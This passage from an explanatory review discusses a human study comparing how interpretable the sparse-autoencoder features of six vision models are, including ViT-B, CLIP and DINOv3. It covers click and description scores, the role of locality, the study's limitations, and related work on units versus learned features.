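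To choose which features to test, the team trained a simple classifier to recognise ImageNet's classes from each frozen model's features. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer, which gave 1,677 trials per model. Some features were selected for several photographs, so the number of different features was lower, from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

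### Clicking and describing

Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it fired, and a synthetic image generated to activate it. In one task, they clicked the spot on a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. In the other, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

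The click score, which Colin and colleagues call localizability, compares the clicked spot with the feature's heatmap for the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap with lower values than the clicked spot, and m the share with values below the map's average. The score is

- 0.5 × p/m if the spot is below average
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

When a feature fires in one small area, 70% of its heatmap might be below the map's average. A click on a spot hotter than 85% of the map would then score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75, and a click on a spot hotter than 35% would score 0.25.

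The descriptions were scored on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches small image crops around the feature's strongest responses, measured with a CLIP model. Descriptions paired with the wrong features have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

The table gives the click scores out of 100. The second click column uses the same clicks but a different method of making the heatmaps.

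| Model | Learned from | Click score | Click score, other heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
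| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat the four other models of its size at both tasks. The tasks are very different, yet their scores had correlations of about 0.8 across the models, so the ranking isn't an artifact of the clicking task. Using CLIP to score the descriptions doesn't seem to explain the description results either. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other models, including a version of SigLIP, and each time ViT-B ranked first among the models of its size and SigLIP ranked last.

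The differences in plausibility were modest. Descriptions of ViT-B's features scored 0.083 above mismatched descriptions, compared with 0.070 for DINOv3. So people could describe many features of the self-supervised models, though somewhat less well than those of supervised models.

Confidence was a poor guide to understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. Deciding that a unit or feature makes sense by looking at its top images may therefore be unreliable.

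### Interpretability and task performance

Colin and colleagues also asked whether more capable models have less interpretable features. They found no significant correlation between a model's interpretability and its accuracy on ImageNet, its ability to outline objects and surfaces in scenes, or its ability to tell which parts of an image belong to the same object. They conclude that interpretability is "orthogonal to task performance".

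Six models are too few to support a conclusion that strong, because a correlation among six must be beyond about ±0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, and those for outlining were between −0.54 and −0.77. Across 835 networks, the correlation between accuracy and interpretability, as measured by the automated score, was about −0.5. The new data fit a moderate trade-off of that size at least as well as they fit no relation. Only the third task showed no sign of a trade-off, with correlations close to zero.

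### Locality

The best predictor of interpretability was locality, meaning how far a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it on the heatmaps with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

where x is the list of n pixel values, ‖x‖₁ is their sum and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a map of only four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 1)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. A uniform map, (1, 1, 1, 1), gives (2 − 2)/1 = 0, and (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59.

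Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. People can point to and name a dog's ear when a feature fires on it, but they have to guess what the active areas have in common when a feature fires across most of a living room.

DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and its click score was 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's. If locality is the reason, a training objective could make features easier to understand without labels. But the two models also differ in other ways, and nobody has yet tested the effect of encouraging local features on its own.

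In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on single units and found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did in the two-choice test. They compared individual units, while Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models. The tasks also differed, because choosing between two images doesn't require knowing where in the image a unit responds.

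The correlation across models could also easily be accidental, because the label-trained models came first and second on most measures. Anything else that distinguishes them from the other four will therefore correlate with interpretability. A better test would compare local and diffuse features within each model.

Another possible predictor was whether a model groups things into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. The correlations with interpretability were about 0.85 on one set of human judgements, but 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant on a second set. The team calculated more than thirty correlations, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The evidence for this predictor is much weaker than for locality.

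### Other explanations for the gap

Colin and colleagues say that neither self-supervision nor captions can be the cause of the lower scores, because models trained either way scored lower. They attribute the scores to the general style of pretraining that the four models share. But self-supervision and captions could each lower scores for different reasons. Only the two DINO models are relevant to the comparison between labels and self-supervision, since CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions that people wrote.

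The scores also vary widely among models with the same kind of training. The two DINO models are 8.6 points apart, the two caption models 8.3, and the two label-trained models 5.7. By comparison, ViT-B leads DINOv3 by 6.4 points. Knowing that a model is self-supervised is therefore less useful for predicting its click score than knowing which self-supervised model it is.

ViT-B's lead depends partly on how the heatmaps are made. With the other heatmap method, ViT-B is still first and DINOv2 and SigLIP are still last, but ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops below both DINOv3 and CLIP. There is good evidence that DINOv2's features are harder to locate than ViT-B's. The evidence is much weaker for DINOv3, although its description scores were also lower.

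Training data could account for some of the gap. DINOv2 learned from a far broader set of images than ImageNet and may have features for things that rarely appear in ImageNet. None of the six models is a self-supervised transformer trained only on the images used to train the supervised model. Such a model would separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, as UniMoCo's networks did for detector counts.

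The choice of features may favour label training as well. All the tested features were important for recognising ImageNet classes, which is close to what a label-trained model learns to do. A DINO model's clearest features may represent things that the classifier doesn't need. Selecting features by importance ensures that they matter for a real task, but it doesn't show how the models would compare on a random sample of features.

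The autoencoders reproduced about 72% of the variation in the activations of the two label-trained models, 80% to 82% for the DINO models, and 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues point out that better reproduction did not go with higher interpretability, so it can't explain why some models ranked higher. Poorer reproduction could, however, have made a model seem more interpretable. If the 28% of variation missing for ViT-B contains the parts that are hardest to understand, the test examined an unusually clear portion of that model.

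The team also ran no control for its click task. ImageNet photographs usually have one main object, and features that help to classify it will often activate on it. Someone who ignored the explanation and always clicked on the main object might therefore score well above 50, especially for a model whose features activate mainly on objects. Asking people to click without any explanation would supply the second term of the utility formula for each model. ViT-B also ranked ahead of the other models of its size on the description task, which is less open to this objection.

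### Units or learned features

Whatever explains the gap, it is not evidence about axis alignment. The autoencoder starts by taking weighted sums of the activations. If a rotation Q mixed all the units in a layer, an autoencoder with the weights W₁Qᵀ would find exactly the same features, because

W₁Qᵀ(Qe) = W₁e

If its output weights were rotated to match, it would also reproduce the activations equally well. A model with a separate unit for every concept and a rotated copy of that model could therefore score identically on Colin and colleagues' test. The usual training losses are also unchanged by such a rotation, so the test can detect how an objective affects which features a model learns, but not how it affects whether single units represent them.

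Whether that is a defect depends on what researchers should be trying to interpret. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) argue against interpreting single units. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting the features overlap, which is known as superposition. A unit then responds to a mixture of unrelated patterns. They found that testing only units can hide differences between convolutional networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. That is one possible explanation for why the nine networks of 2023 looked so similar.

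Other human tests had similar results. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found combinations of a few neurons, in both image networks and the visual cortex, that were more interpretable than the individual neurons in them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* is closer to the 2017 work because it studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels. It compared units with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and found that the components explained the network more completely and understandably.

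This is consistent with the 2017 rotation experiment, in which random directions matched far fewer concepts than units did. Units can be much more interpretable than random directions and still less interpretable than well-chosen directions such as principal components.

Sparse autoencoder features aren't always more interpretable than units, however. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two using their automated score. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units averaged 0.91, the features were about as interpretable as the units. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.85, the features reached 0.92. The benefit seems to depend on how mixed the units are, so replacing units with features could help some models in a comparison more than others.

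The features can also change when the autoencoder is retrained. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model, starting from different random weights, and found matches for 84% of DINOv2's features but only about half of DINOv3's and CLIP's. When they counted only the matched features, the click scores changed by at most 3.3 points and both label-trained models still scored highest.

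It is also unclear how to tell a good set of features from a bad one. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a test from language research to autoencoders trained on image models, including DINOv2 and SigLIP. A language model reads captions of image patches and a feature's activation on each patch, and guesses what the feature represents. A language model then uses that guess to predict the feature's activations on other images. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The team also checked the method in a study with people.

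The standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as how sparse its features are and how well it reproduces the activations, did not correlate with this score or with one another. An autoencoder can therefore do well on the measures researchers usually optimise without having features that people understand. The results of comparisons between models may also depend on the measure used, which makes the agreement between Colin and colleagues' two tasks more valuable.

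Researchers usually interpret both units and features by looking at a handful of the images that activate them most strongly. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that this is unreliable for both. Many of the images above a high cut-off are only just above it, so a small change in the cut-off can change which images are included and make the same feature appear to mean something else.

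Recent work on language models has renewed the case for analyzing single units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with the neurons in one type of layer as with autoencoder features.

This result may not hold for image models, and it doesn't compare labels with self-supervision. But the click and description tasks would work just as well for single units. If people understood ViT-B's features and units about equally well, but DINOv3's features much better than its units, that would be direct evidence that self-supervised training leaves concepts more spread out across units. If both models showed the same drop from features to units, the difference between them would lie in what they had learned.
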